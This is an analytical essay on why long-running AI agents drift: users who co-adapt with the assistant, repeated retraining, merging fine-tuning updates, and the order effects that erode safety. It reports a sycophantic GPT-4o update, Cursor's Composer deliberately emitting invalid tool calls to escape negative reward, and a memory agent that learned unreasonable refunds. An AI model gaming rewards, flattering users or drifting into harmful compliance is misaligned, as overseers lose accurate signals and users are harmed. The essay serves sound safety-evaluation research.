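Suh and colleagues warn that a simulator has to stay realistic as the assistant changes, so one check at the start may not be enough. A simulator that reacts realistically to a careful assistant might object far too rarely to one that has stopped asking for approval. The laboratory could pause the run at, say, sessions 1,000 and 2,000, copy the assistant, and have people and simulated users respond to the same pieces of its work. If people object much more often than the simulated users do, the laboratory should correct the simulator and repeat the run from the last checkpoint where the two agreed.

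## Users who change in response to the agent

A simulated user that matches real people on the first day of a deployment may not match them on day 90, because by then the people will have changed as they got used to the assistant. The assistant also keeps learning from the changed users, and this mutual adjustment is called co-adaptation.

With the office assistant's invoices, it could work like this:

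1. The assistant pays a few small invoices without asking, and the payments are correct.
2. The user comes to expect this and checks fewer payments.
3. Because she checks less, she notices fewer mistakes and objects less often.
4. The assistant's notes and the developer's training data now contain fewer objections, so the assistant asks for approval even less, and she checks less again.

A user's requests may change too. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) describes a user who begins with detailed prompts and later writes short ones, because the assistant fills in the rest from information it has about her. Its guesses stay in the context and influence its next guesses, so its replies depend less and less on what she has just written. Yao illustrates this feedback loop with an invented scene and reports no experiment, so it is a hypothesis.

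A simulated user with a fixed persona breaks the loop at step 2. It checks payments as carefully in session 3,000 as in session 1, so the laboratory assistant keeps receiving objections that the deployed assistant no longer gets. A fixed persona can also object too little, since a real user who has lost money might start checking everything. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) recommends simulators whose preferences and behaviour change with experience, including their experience of the agent.

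### Retraining on data the model has changed

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analysed a simpler version of this loop. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes a default more likely. The bank then retrains its model on data that the model helped to create.

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, or weights. D(θ) is the distribution of data that people produce while model θ is in use, and Z is one example from it. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on that example. In each round t, the developer collects data under the current model and chooses the best model for those data:

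θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model. If the parameters move by a distance d, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε × d. The loss must curve upward everywhere by at least γ, and its slope can change no faster than β as the parameters or the data change. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by εβ/γ or less, so convergence is quick when people barely react and slow when ε is close to γ/β.

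Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 when the model predicts 0.5 or more and 1 when it predicts less, so successive models alternate between predicting 1 and 0 forever.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the office assistant will stabilize, because the proof requires a simple bowl-shaped loss, which language models don't have. It also assumes that the data depend only on the current model, so that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. But people remember earlier versions. If the developer restored the original assistant in June, a user who had stopped checking payments in April would probably not start checking them again right away.

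### A loop with one variable

Suppose a single number, a, measures how much the assistant agrees with its users. The agreement they want, u, depends on how much they already get:

u = 1 + e × a

The number e is how much more agreement they want for each extra unit they receive. At every update, the developer sets a equal to u. If a starts at 0, it develops as follows:

| After update | Fixed users (e = 0) | e = 0.5 | e = 0.9 |
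|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.94 | 4.10 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.00 | 6.51 |
| 29 | 1 | 2.00 | 9.53 |
| Endpoint | 1 | 2 | 10 |

Agreement settles at 1/(1 − e) when e is below 1. If users are fixed, it gets there in one update. It takes 5 updates to come within 5 percent of that endpoint when e is 0.5, and 29 when e is 0.9. If e is 1, agreement rises by 1 at every update indefinitely. This threshold at e = 1 matches the theorem's condition, because if the loss is the squared difference between a and u, γ/β equals 1 and ε equals e.

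A laboratory that used fixed simulated users would report an endpoint of 1 in all three cases, which is too low by a factor of ten when e is 0.9. A single update wouldn't reveal the error, because all three columns start with the same number. A laboratory that measured e would need to do so precisely, because raising e from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the endpoint to 20.

The endpoint may also be a bad one. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the flips of a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. If μ is the part of the bias that doesn't depend on the model, retraining settles at μ/(1 − ε), but loss is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε). An assistant and its user could likewise settle into a stable routine in which nobody checks the invoices.

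### Evidence from real users

To demonstrate a closed loop, a study has to show that the agent changed its users and that the changed users then changed the agent. Few studies are designed to do this. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviewed 50 works. Neither the person nor the AI adapted in 23 of them, only one of the two adapted in 20, and both adapted in 7.

An incident at OpenAI gives evidence about how users can change an agent. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.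 Users' stored memories also made the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI has no evidence that they generally do.

Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

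The incident shows that users' approval can push a model toward agreeing with them, but not that the model had first made them want more agreement. The update was withdrawn too soon for us to find out. OpenAI says that "AI and society have co-evolved", meaning that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for personal advice much more often than a year before. But it gives no figures and doesn't say how much of that change the model caused.

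*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) studied 1,364 participants in the US for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal problems every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and a fourth group used no AI. Participants with the sycophantic AI felt increasingly understood by it. Compared with the neutral group, their preference for advice from friends and family over the AI's was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70).

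The researchers reset the chat history after every conversation, so the agent could not adapt. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a fixed agent can change people, but it does not test what happens when the agent also changes in response to them. The shift in whom people would ask for advice also appeared early and then persisted, which looks more like a one-time change than a self-reinforcing process.

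In a separate experiment, 500 people tried three AIs, and 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one. A developer who trained on those choices would get a more sycophantic model. But to estimate e, we would need to know whether people choose the sycophantic AI more often after weeks of using it, and neither experiment tested that.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026) came closer to a closed loop. In the study, 992 people discussed relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. The AI received a summary of earlier conversations in one group, a survey-based profile in another, and no personal information in the third. In all three groups, people came to feel closer to the AI and became more willing to take its advice over the five days. Memory did not significantly affect how fast either increased.

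Memory seemed to affect what people revealed. Personal disclosures rose by about 0.16 per session without personalisation and by about 0.25 with memory. Those disclosures could then enter the next summary, so the person and the AI were each responding to the other. But the result was exploratory, with no correction for multiple tests, and participants' own ratings of how much they disclosed did not differ between groups. The outcomes also measure the people, so we can't tell from them whether the AI's advice changed as its memory grew.

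### Habits in the logs

Records of ordinary use suggest that people's prompting habits change less than the loop might suggest. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Individuals' messages became 6 to 10 percent more complex, and the variety of tasks they tried fell by roughly 10 to 30 percent. The user population as a whole changed about three times as much as individuals did, mainly because new users arrived with different habits.

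*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) found that users' ways of phrasing requests settled within three to five sessions. The study covered 7,955 users in WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their data. But when 246 of these users switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing began to vary again. They had chosen to switch, so they may be unusually curious. Still, a simulation in which users keep the same habits after the model is replaced could miss a period when real users are unusually open to change.

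A user's trust in an agent can change while their phrasing stays the same. A user may write "pay the printer" in the same words for six months while checking fewer and fewer of the payments. The Copilot study measured things like message length and type of task, which wouldn't reveal this change.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked for the whole loop. They propose that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs again. In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂. People treat the AI as an independent source, although it has partly learned its view from them, so they count their own evidence twice. The group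 becomes confident in a false answer if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. The researchers also ran a simulation in which 100 agents, all played by GPT-4.1 Nano, repeatedly consulted an authority that summarised their own opinions. On all four topics, opinions gathered near one end of the scale. This shows that the mechanism can work among language models, but such a simulation can't establish how strongly people react.

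Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about people in a year of WildChat conversations. They measured the diversity of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages, and tested whether its trend turned downward when the site switched to a new version of a GPT model. On their main measure, it did at all three switches they could test. Over the whole period, however, diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users.

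This may not be a closed loop, for several reasons. The researchers assume that each new version had learned from conversations like those in WildChat, but they could not observe its training data. They also say they aren't certain why diversity dropped. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat users resemble only the most active Copilot users, and that many of the conversations look like automated requests. A new version might also attract different people. The six analyses that follow the same users over time guard against that, but their evidence is weaker. All six point toward less diversity, but only two are statistically significant.

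### Simulated users that learn

The most direct fix is to give the simulated user a memory and a rule for changing. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) does this for simulated shoppers, each of whom has a profile based on a real person's past behaviour, a short-term memory of recent choices and a complete history. The model periodically uses the history to update the profile, so past recommendations can influence what the shopper wants next. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also simulates the delayed results of people's actions in a shared environment. In one 60-day simulation, its method produced more meaningful chains of events and fewer near-duplicate actions than four simpler methods. Those results concern how coherent and varied the simulated life is, so the users might still change in ways that real people don't.

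For the office assistant, the rule could set the user's chance of checking each payment. Suppose the chance starts at 100 percent, and each payment that seems fine multiplies it by 0.99. If she catches a mistake, it returns to 100 percent. After 100 payments with no mistake caught, the chance is 37 percent, and after 300 it is 5 percent. Mistakes that she misses count as payments that seem fine, so they also make her check less.

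The result depends heavily on an invented number. With 0.999 instead of 0.99, she would still check 74 percent of payments after 300. If a language model decides how the user changes, the result still depends on an assumption, but one that is harder to see. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Long-term Measurements* that most simulators cover only a few sessions and that longer simulations tend to become unrealistic. A laboratory should therefore run the experiment with several rules, including one in which the user never changes. If the assistant drifts under all of them, the finding doesn't depend on knowing exactly how people adapt.

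### Panels and usage logs

Researchers can get better numbers from a panel, a group of real people who use the agent repeatedly while researchers measure how they change. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI that randomly assigned people to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with an AI every day for a month. For the office assistant, a month-long panel could measure how quickly people stop checking payments, and the laboratory could use that rate in its simulated user.

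A full 180-day panel would cost $6,000 per person, assuming 100 minutes a day at the $20 an hour that Akbulut and colleagues paid. Their study lost 9.75 percent of its participants between the first session and the fifth. If people kept leaving at that rate, about 1 percent would remain after 180 days, although the rate would probably slow once the least committed had gone. Those who stay may be the ones who like the assistant most. Participants who know that researchers are watching may also check the assistant's work more carefully than they would in their jobs.

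A panel can also test whether users and the assistant change each other. The laboratory could give half the participants an assistant that uses its notes from earlier sessions, and the other half one that writes notes but can't read them until the final tests. If users of the first assistant check less than the other group, and its notes lead to more unapproved payments in the final tests, co-adaptation is a plausible cause. But an assistant can also reinforce its own habits by rereading its notes, so the laboratory would need to record how often people in each group check and object.

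Developers could use logs to estimate a rule for how users change, without recruiting anyone. Logs cover many more people over much longer periods, but the rule has to be fitted to changes within individuals. A laboratory that fitted it to the average of all Copilot users would mistake the arrival of new users for adaptation, and its simulated user would change about three times too fast. Logs also omit people after they stop using the product, and they can't show how users would respond to behaviour that no released version has had. Random differences between versions would help separate the agent's effect from other influences on users, but Mitchell and colleagues note that companies hold most of the relevant data privately.

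### Why people can't be sped up

An agent can skip the hours between sessions, but people sleep, forget and talk to colleagues during those hours. They learn about some mistakes only when a bank statement or a supplier's reminder arrives, and they also change their goals for reasons unrelated to the agent. If a person had to complete 3,600 sessions in 36 hours, their behavior would mostly reflect exhaustion.

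The spacing of events can change their meaning. Mitchell and colleagues compare a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation with one who mentions them once a week for ten weeks. The second pattern may point to a more serious problem. Similarly, a user would see ten mistakes in an afternoon as a software fault, but might come to put up with one every few weeks.

In the one-variable example, suppose e is 0.9 and people move a tenth of the way each day toward the agreement they would want given the assistant's current behaviour. Every night, the developer updates the assistant to match what people currently want. If the agreement people want and the agreement the assistant gives both start at 1, agreement reaches about 8.5 after 180 days. In a 36-hour run with real people, it reaches only about 1.1, even if the laboratory makes all 180 updates. Simulated users could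 complete the full change in that time, but only because the laboratory has already decided how fast they adapt.

Comparing beginners with people who have already used the assistant for six months avoids the wait, but differences that existed beforehand could look like effects of use. In the Copilot data, people who became heavy users behaved differently from the start. Experienced users who rarely check payments may have been trusting on their first day, and more cautious people may have stopped using the assistant long before the study began.

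## Merging many small fine-tuning updates

A laboratory can speed up the assistant's training, though not the people who use it. Suppose the developer fine-tunes the office assistant every night on 100 examples from that day's conversations. Over 180 days, this adds up to 180 updates and 18,000 examples. Each update starts from the weights that the previous one produced. The laboratory wants to replace these 180 updates with 18 updates of 1,000 examples each.

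Timings from *SafeAnchor* suggest how much time merging could save. On two graphics processors, a model with 7 billion parameters took about 8 seconds per training step, and the tests after each update took about 10 minutes. If the assistant trains three times on each night's examples, 16 at a time, an update has 19 steps and takes 2.6 minutes. Excluding the time the assistant spends handling sessions, all 180 updates would then take 37 hours, mostly for testing, while the 18 merged updates would take less than 11 hours.

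| Setting | Nightly | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Number of updates | 180 | 18 |
| New examples per update | 100 | 1,000 |
| Old examples replayed per update | 10 | 100 |
| Order | One night after another | Ten nights mixed together |
| Learning rate | η | Depends on the method |

Replay means training again on stored examples, often to preserve an earlier skill or safety behaviour. If the laboratory still used 10 replayed examples per update after merging, their share of each update's examples would fall from 9 percent to 1 percent.

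The laboratory can merge updates in two ways. The first is to pool ten nights of examples and still train on 16 at a time. This takes 188 steps instead of 190, so the learning rate can stay the same, and the main thing lost is the order of the nights. The second is to pool the examples and also average each step over ten times as many of them. This takes only a tenth of the steps, but the learning rate has to change.

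### When small steps add up

To see how the learning rate should change, treat each night's training as a single step. Let w be the model's weights and gᵢ(w) the gradient for night i, which is the direction in which the error on that night's examples rises fastest. Plain gradient descent moves the weights a little in the opposite direction, and the learning rate η sets how far. After ten nights, the weights are

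w₁₀ = w₀ − η [g₁(w₀) + g₂(w₁) + … + g₁₀(w₉)]

A merged step with learning rate η′ averages the ten gradients, all measured at the starting weights:

w′ = w₀ − (η′/10) [g₁(w₀) + g₂(w₀) + … + g₁₀(w₀)]

If the gradients hardly change over the ten nights, the two brackets are nearly equal, and the results match when η′ = 10η. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017) use this argument in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* to explain the linear scaling rule, which multiplies the learning rate by k when a step averages over k times as many examples. Averaging over more examples reduces each one's influence, and *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) points out that the higher learning rate restores it. A laboratory that forgot to raise the learning rate would move the weights only about a tenth as far, and might conclude that the assistant was stable.

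The gradients do change if the steps are too large. Take a single weight whose error curve is a bowl with curvature h. Each step multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηh. Starting from a distance of 1, the remaining distance is:

| ηh | After ten nightly steps | After one merged step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 0.01 | 0.904 | 0.900 |
| 0.1 | 0.349 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.107 | −1 |

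In the last row, each merged step moves the weight to the opposite side of the bowl, just as far from the bottom. After 18 such steps the weight is back where it started, so the laboratory would report no change, although 180 nightly steps would have taken the weight almost to the bottom.

Merging therefore needs 10ηh to be well below 1. *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) gives a similar condition for whole networks, that the number of merged steps times the learning rate must be much smaller than a critical learning rate. A real model has many directions with different curvatures, so merging can work in most of them and still fail in the most sharply curved ones.

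The rule can hold over a wide range of batch sizes. Goyal and colleagues got the same accuracy when they trained an image classifier with between 256 and 8,192 images per step, but accuracy fell quickly above that. The rule also failed at the start of training, when the weights were changing fast, so the researchers raised the learning rate gradually over the first five passes through the data. Fine-tuning starts from a trained model, but its gradients may also change quickly when a new kind of task arrives.

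### The square-root rule for Adam

Developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam or a close variant. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If random differences between examples make up most of the gradient, averaging over ten times as many examples makes the gradient about √10 times smaller. Adam then divides by a smaller number, so its steps are √10 times larger for the same average gradient. The learning rate therefore only has to rise by another factor of √10, or about 3.2.

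Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) derive this square-root rule in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*. Their simplest case uses RMSprop, a relative of Adam. Over k steps, the average change in a weight has size kηg/σ, and the variance of the change is kη², where η is the learning rate, g is the average gradient and σ is the size of the noise. Merging ten steps into one replaces k with k/10 and σ with σ/√10. Multiplying η by √10 then leaves both quantities the same.

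If the laboratory used the linear rule instead, the average change would be 3.2 times too large and the variance ten times too large, so the laboratory could report a lot of drift that the nightly updates would not cause. *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021) compared the two rules for Adam on 16 video games and found the square-root rule clearly better, though it notes that earlier researchers had succeeded with the linear rule.

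The square-root rule holds only when noise dominates. If all the examples push the model the same way, Adam's steps are about the same size however many examples they average over, so one merged step needs ten times the learning rate to replace ten steps. A month of nearly identical invoice approvals could come close to this case. Merging also lengthens the period that Adam's running averages cover, so the laboratory has to adjust their settings too. With a common setting, the average of recent gradients covers roughly the last ten steps, which is ten nights before merging and 100 nights afterwards.

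### Swapping two nights

Neither rule preserves the effects of order. Suppose the assistant trains on night 1 and then on night 2, again with plain gradient descent. Let g₁ and g₂ be the two gradients at the starting weights. H₁ and H₂ are the corresponding Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives, which describe how each gradient changes as the weights move. The first step moves the weights by −ηg₁, so the gradient for night 2 becomes approximately g₂ − ηH₂g₁. After both steps,

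w(1, 2) ≈ w₀ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁

In the opposite order,

w(2, 1) ≈ w₀ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₁g₂

Subtracting the second from the first gives the effect of the order:

w(1, 2) − w(2, 1) ≈ η²(H₂g₁ − H₁g₂)

A merged step gives only w₀ − η(g₁ + g₂), without either of the η² terms.

For example, let a single weight w measure how readily the assistant pays invoices without asking. Night 1's examples pull it toward 1, with an error of (w − 1)²/2, and night 2's pull it toward −1, with an error of (w + 1)²/2. Starting from 0 with a learning rate of η = 0.1, the weight ends at −0.01 if night 2 comes last and at 0.01 if night 1 does. With η = 0.5, it ends at −0.25 or 0.25. In each case the weight ends closer to the later night's target, and raising the learning rate fivefold makes the difference between the two orders 25 times as large. The merged step leaves the weight at 0.

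The 180 nights form 16,110 pairs. Merging the nights in blocks of ten, with the blocks in their original order, loses the order of only 810 pairs, or 5 percent. Shuffling all 18,000 examples first would lose the order of every pair.

### Three harmless tasks in six orders

The expansion assumes small steps, and real fine-tuning may take thousands of them. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested the effect of order directly. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in all six possible orders. The tasks were completing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions, with 5,000 examples each.

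After each task, the model received 240 harmful requests, and an automatic judge counted how many it complied with. Before any fine-tuning, Mistral complied with 52.1 percent and Llama with 5.8 percent. The table gives the percentages after the first, second and third tasks.

| Order of tasks | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 59.2, 72.5, 76.2 | 30.4, 30.4, 43.3 |
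| Science, summaries, code | 65.4, 72.9, 57.9 | 10.4, 22.1, 19.6 |
| Summaries, code, science | 68.3, 66.2, 74.6 | 28.7, 30.4, 52.1 |
| Code, science, summaries | 59.2, 75.0, 73.8 | 30.4, 34.6, 33.8 |
| Summaries, science, code | 68.3, 75.8, 67.1 | 28.7, 38.8, 24.6 |
| Science, code, summaries | 65.4, 62.5, 62.5 | 10.4, 22.1, 27.9 |

Every sequence made the model less safe, but how much depended heavily on the order of the tasks. Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6 to 52.1 percent after training on the same examples. Chance probably doesn't explain this range, because repeating the first order with three random seeds gave a standard deviation of only 2.5 points. The last task mattered most. Science questions raised Llama's rate to only 10.4 percent when they came first, but the two orders that ended with them averaged 47.7 percent.

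The damage occurred even without switching between tasks. When the researchers split 5,000 code examples into three consecutive updates, compliance rose by 17.5 points in Mistral and 22.9 in Llama. In a smaller check with Gemma-2-9B, which was safer at the start, average compliance rose from 2.1 to 8.5 percent.

SafeAnchor's results on order are quite different. SafeAnchor fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on medicine, law and code in all six orders, with nearly the same training settings. It measured safety with a score out of 100 that averages refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of bias. The score fell from 91.4 to between 40.5 and 44.9, and the order made slightly less difference than the random seed. The two studies used different models and tasks, and averaging the three measures may also hide an effect of order on one of them.

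The same researchers extended one sequence to five subjects. The score fell to 78.3, 61.5, 43.6, 32.7 and then 24.9. The losses grew over the first three updates and then shrank, probably because the model had few refusals left to lose. A laboratory that stopped after three updates would have had trouble predicting the score after the fifth.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* tested three training orders on Llama-3.1-8B, all starting with general instructions. With randomly selected training examples, the model complied with 31.9 percent of harmful requests when maths, medicine and reading comprehension followed in that order. The rate was 7.8 percent with medicine, maths and reading, and 15.5 percent with reading, medicine and maths. The paper describes its own method as robust because it gave the lowest rate in all three orders, but that rate still ranged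 from 0.8 to 18.3 percent. The exact differences are uncertain because the first order's figures also varied a lot between stages of training, and the other two have no reported margin of error.

The method works by leaving out examples with unusually large gradients. On Qwen2.5-7B, training on the fifth of examples with the largest gradients raised harmful compliance from 2.1 to 18.4 percent, while training on a middle fifth raised it only to 5.8 percent. The high-gradient examples were harmless, and most had very short answers, unlike the model's usual wordy ones. A laboratory that keeps only part of the stream, as well as merging it, could therefore drop the examples that most increase harmful compliance.

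### Two kinds of replay

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested whether replay could prevent the loss of safety. They mixed the same 500 stored examples into the training for every task. Of these, 350 were harmful requests with refusals, and 150 were harmless requests with helpful answers. The model could learn from them in two ways:

- **Supervised exposure** trains the model to give the stored answers.
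- **Distillation** trains the model to keep the same output scores on these examples as the original model.

The table shows averages over three of the six orders. "Over-refusal" is the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused.

| Training | Mistral: harmful compliance | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: harmful compliance | Llama: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
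| Original model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| No replay | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Supervised exposure | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Distillation | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Distillation kept each model close to its original behaviour, including Mistral's readiness to help with harmful requests. Exposure nearly eliminated harmful compliance but made Mistral refuse two-thirds of the harmless requests. Llama already refused most of those harmless requests, but its refusal rate on an easier harmless set rose from 4.8 to 24.9 percent. Scores on the three tasks barely differed between methods, so a developer who tracked only those scores would have missed the change in refusals.

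Replay also reduced the effect of order. With both kinds of replay, the final rate of harmful compliance in Mistral varied by 2.6 points across all six orders, compared with 18.3 points without replay. In Llama, the range shrank from 32.5 points to 1.3. This is partly because rates near zero have little room to vary. Mistral's over-refusal still ranged from 56.0 to 67.8 percent. But merging is probably less risky if a developer replays safety examples in every update.

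### What shuffling removes

If the laboratory shuffles all 18,000 examples before dividing them into 18 updates, it loses the effect of recency. In the bowl example with ηh = 0.01, the first night has 17 percent as much influence on the final weight as the last night, and merging in order gives the first block the same 17 percent relative to the last. Shuffling spreads every night's examples across all the updates, so early and late nights count equally. If the user allowed small payments in March and banned them in May, the deployed assistant would mostly learn the ban, while the laboratory's assistant would learn a mixture of the permission and the ban.

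Shuffling also hides what the model forgets along the way. In the sample selection study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 67.1 percent on maths after ordinary fine-tuning on the maths task. Its maths score fell to 55.3 percent after the medicine task and recovered to 64.5 percent after reading comprehension. Someone who saw only the last score would think little had happened. A deployed assistant would have been worse at maths for a while, and its mistakes from that period could remain in its memory store.

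Safety training may also happen at particular times. If the developer runs it every 30th night, the deployed model goes 29 nights without it. Shuffling puts some safety examples into every update, which protects the laboratory's model throughout. In SafeAnchor's tests, making safety examples 10 percent of the data for each subject raised the final score from 43.6 to 64.8. Shuffling could therefore make the assistant look more stable than it would be between safety sessions. What the model trains on last also matters. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cite an earlier two-task experiment in which safety suffered more when the safety training came first.

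Merging updates removes opportunities to intervene, even when they are merged in the right order. The SafeAnchor method tests the model after every subject and runs extra safety training if the score has fallen more than 5 percent below its original level. It needed this extra training after 3 of 15 updates. A developer who tested the office assistant every night would have 180 chances to correct it, but the merged run has only 18.

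### The same data in fewer updates

The best evidence about merging would come from experiments that divide the same data into different numbers of updates. Goyal and colleagues did something similar by changing the number of images per step, but they measured image-recognition accuracy. None of the three safety studies was designed to test how the number of updates affects a model's values.

The closest test is a control run by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, which used the same task examples but spread them over 1,032 steps per task instead of 936. Average harmful compliance was 71.2 percent instead of 69.6 in Mistral, and 41.7 percent instead of 38.3 in Llama. Those differences are small, but so was the change in the number of steps, and the examples were also grouped differently, so the control provides little evidence about a tenfold merge.

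The sample selection study also tested clipping, which limits the size of the gradients, on the same data. Lowering the limit from 1.0 to 0.5 reduced harmful compliance from 36.7 to 31.2 percent, and a limit of 0.1 gave 32.4 percent. Leaving out high-gradient examples reduced it to 10.2 percent. The study concludes that the choice of examples matters more than the size of the gradients. However, it used a variant of Adam, which divides by the typical gradient size and so undoes much of the clipping. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether larger updates are more dangerous.

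The study describes earlier work in which a model's safety stayed about the same while its weights moved, then collapsed suddenly once they had moved far enough. A single large step could exceed that distance when many small ones would have stayed within it.

A laboratory could test merging on the office assistant with one recorded set of 18,000 examples and three training schedules: 180 nightly updates, 18 merged updates in order, and 18 merged updates after shuffling. Comparing the first two would show the effect of merging, and comparing the last two would show the effect of losing the order. If the percentage of invoices the assistant paid without asking varied between seeds as much as Llama's harmful compliance did, ten runs of each schedule would measure these differences to within about 2.3 percentage points. Because the recording is fixed, the test would miss how each update changes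 the next day's conversations.

The comparison has to use behaviour, because models with similar internal changes can behave very differently. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured the direction in each model's internal activity that separates harmful from harmless requests. In Mistral, this direction moved about equally far from the original after training with no replay (similarity 0.74) and after supervised exposure (0.72), but the first model complied with 69.6 percent of harmful requests and the second with 1.0 percent.

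### Retraining from live use at Cursor

Cursor produces a real stream of updates by retraining its Composer model as often as every five hours. Each cycle uses billions of tokens (pieces of text) from people's work with the current version, and Jackson and colleagues release the retrained model only if tests show no significant regressions. In a comparison with live users, the retrained model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies.

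Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded examples that contained an invalid tool call. Besides asking the evasive questions described earlier, Composer learned to write invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

Cursor had already used this kind of training for Tab, its autocomplete model. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. A suggestion is therefore worthwhile only if the user has more than a 25 percent chance of accepting it. The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. Cursor wanted Tab to show nothing when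 a suggestion was likely to be wrong, but it had not intended the similar zero reward that Composer exploited by making broken calls.

Tab's updates are even more frequent, since releasing a version and collecting the data for the next takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Each update needs fresh data from the current version, so a 36-hour rerun at Composer's pace can fit only seven of the 864 cycles.

Merging those cycles would also change which updates reach users. Cursor can reject one bad version and keep the others. If a laboratory merged ten cycles into one, a regression in a single cycle could block the improvements from the other nine, or it could pass the tests because those improvements hid it.

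## Rare events that set off drift

A shortened run can also miss an event that happens once in thousands of sessions but permanently changes the agent. *Your Agent May Misevolve*, for example, measured the safety of two kinds of agent over time and found a steady decline in one and a sudden collapse in the other.

### One refund

The steady decline came from self-training. Two models with 7 billion parameters invented coding tasks, tried to solve them and learned from the results over 200 training steps. Every ten steps, the researchers gave them 400 harmful requests and measured the percentage of safe responses, which trended clearly downward. The researchers smoothed the published curves, which could hide small jumps, but a test that stopped halfway would probably have shown the decline.

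The collapse happened in a customer-service agent whose weights never changed. In each of 100 rounds, a simulated customer described a problem or asked about a policy. The agent chose an action, such as explaining the policy, arranging an exchange or giving a refund. Another language model rated the response, and the rating went into the agent's memory. In later rounds, the agent saw examples of its past successes and failures, along with the success rate of each action.

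Every ten rounds, the researchers gave the agent ten test queries. Its safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. If the experiment had stopped at round 50, the agent would have looked safe.

The success rates may explain why one refund mattered so much. If the agent had never given a refund, a single high rating would have put the success rate for refunds at 100 percent. After four refunds with low ratings, a high rating would have raised it only to 20 percent. An agent that condenses its memories can also turn a few experiences into a rule that is too broad. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), an agent doing simulated science tasks stored the advice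 that changing a substance's state may require a lighter, a fire or an oven, although some of those tasks require cooling.

The evidence for a sudden collapse is weak. An agent that gave unsafe answers 20 percent of the time would still pass all ten test queries in about 11 percent of tests, so the tests could have missed an earlier decline. According to the paper's appendix, the preference for refunds developed gradually as memories accumulated. The explanation also relies on one incident that the researchers traced in the logs. A stronger test would restart the agent from round 50 several times, with and without the refund, and compare what happened next.

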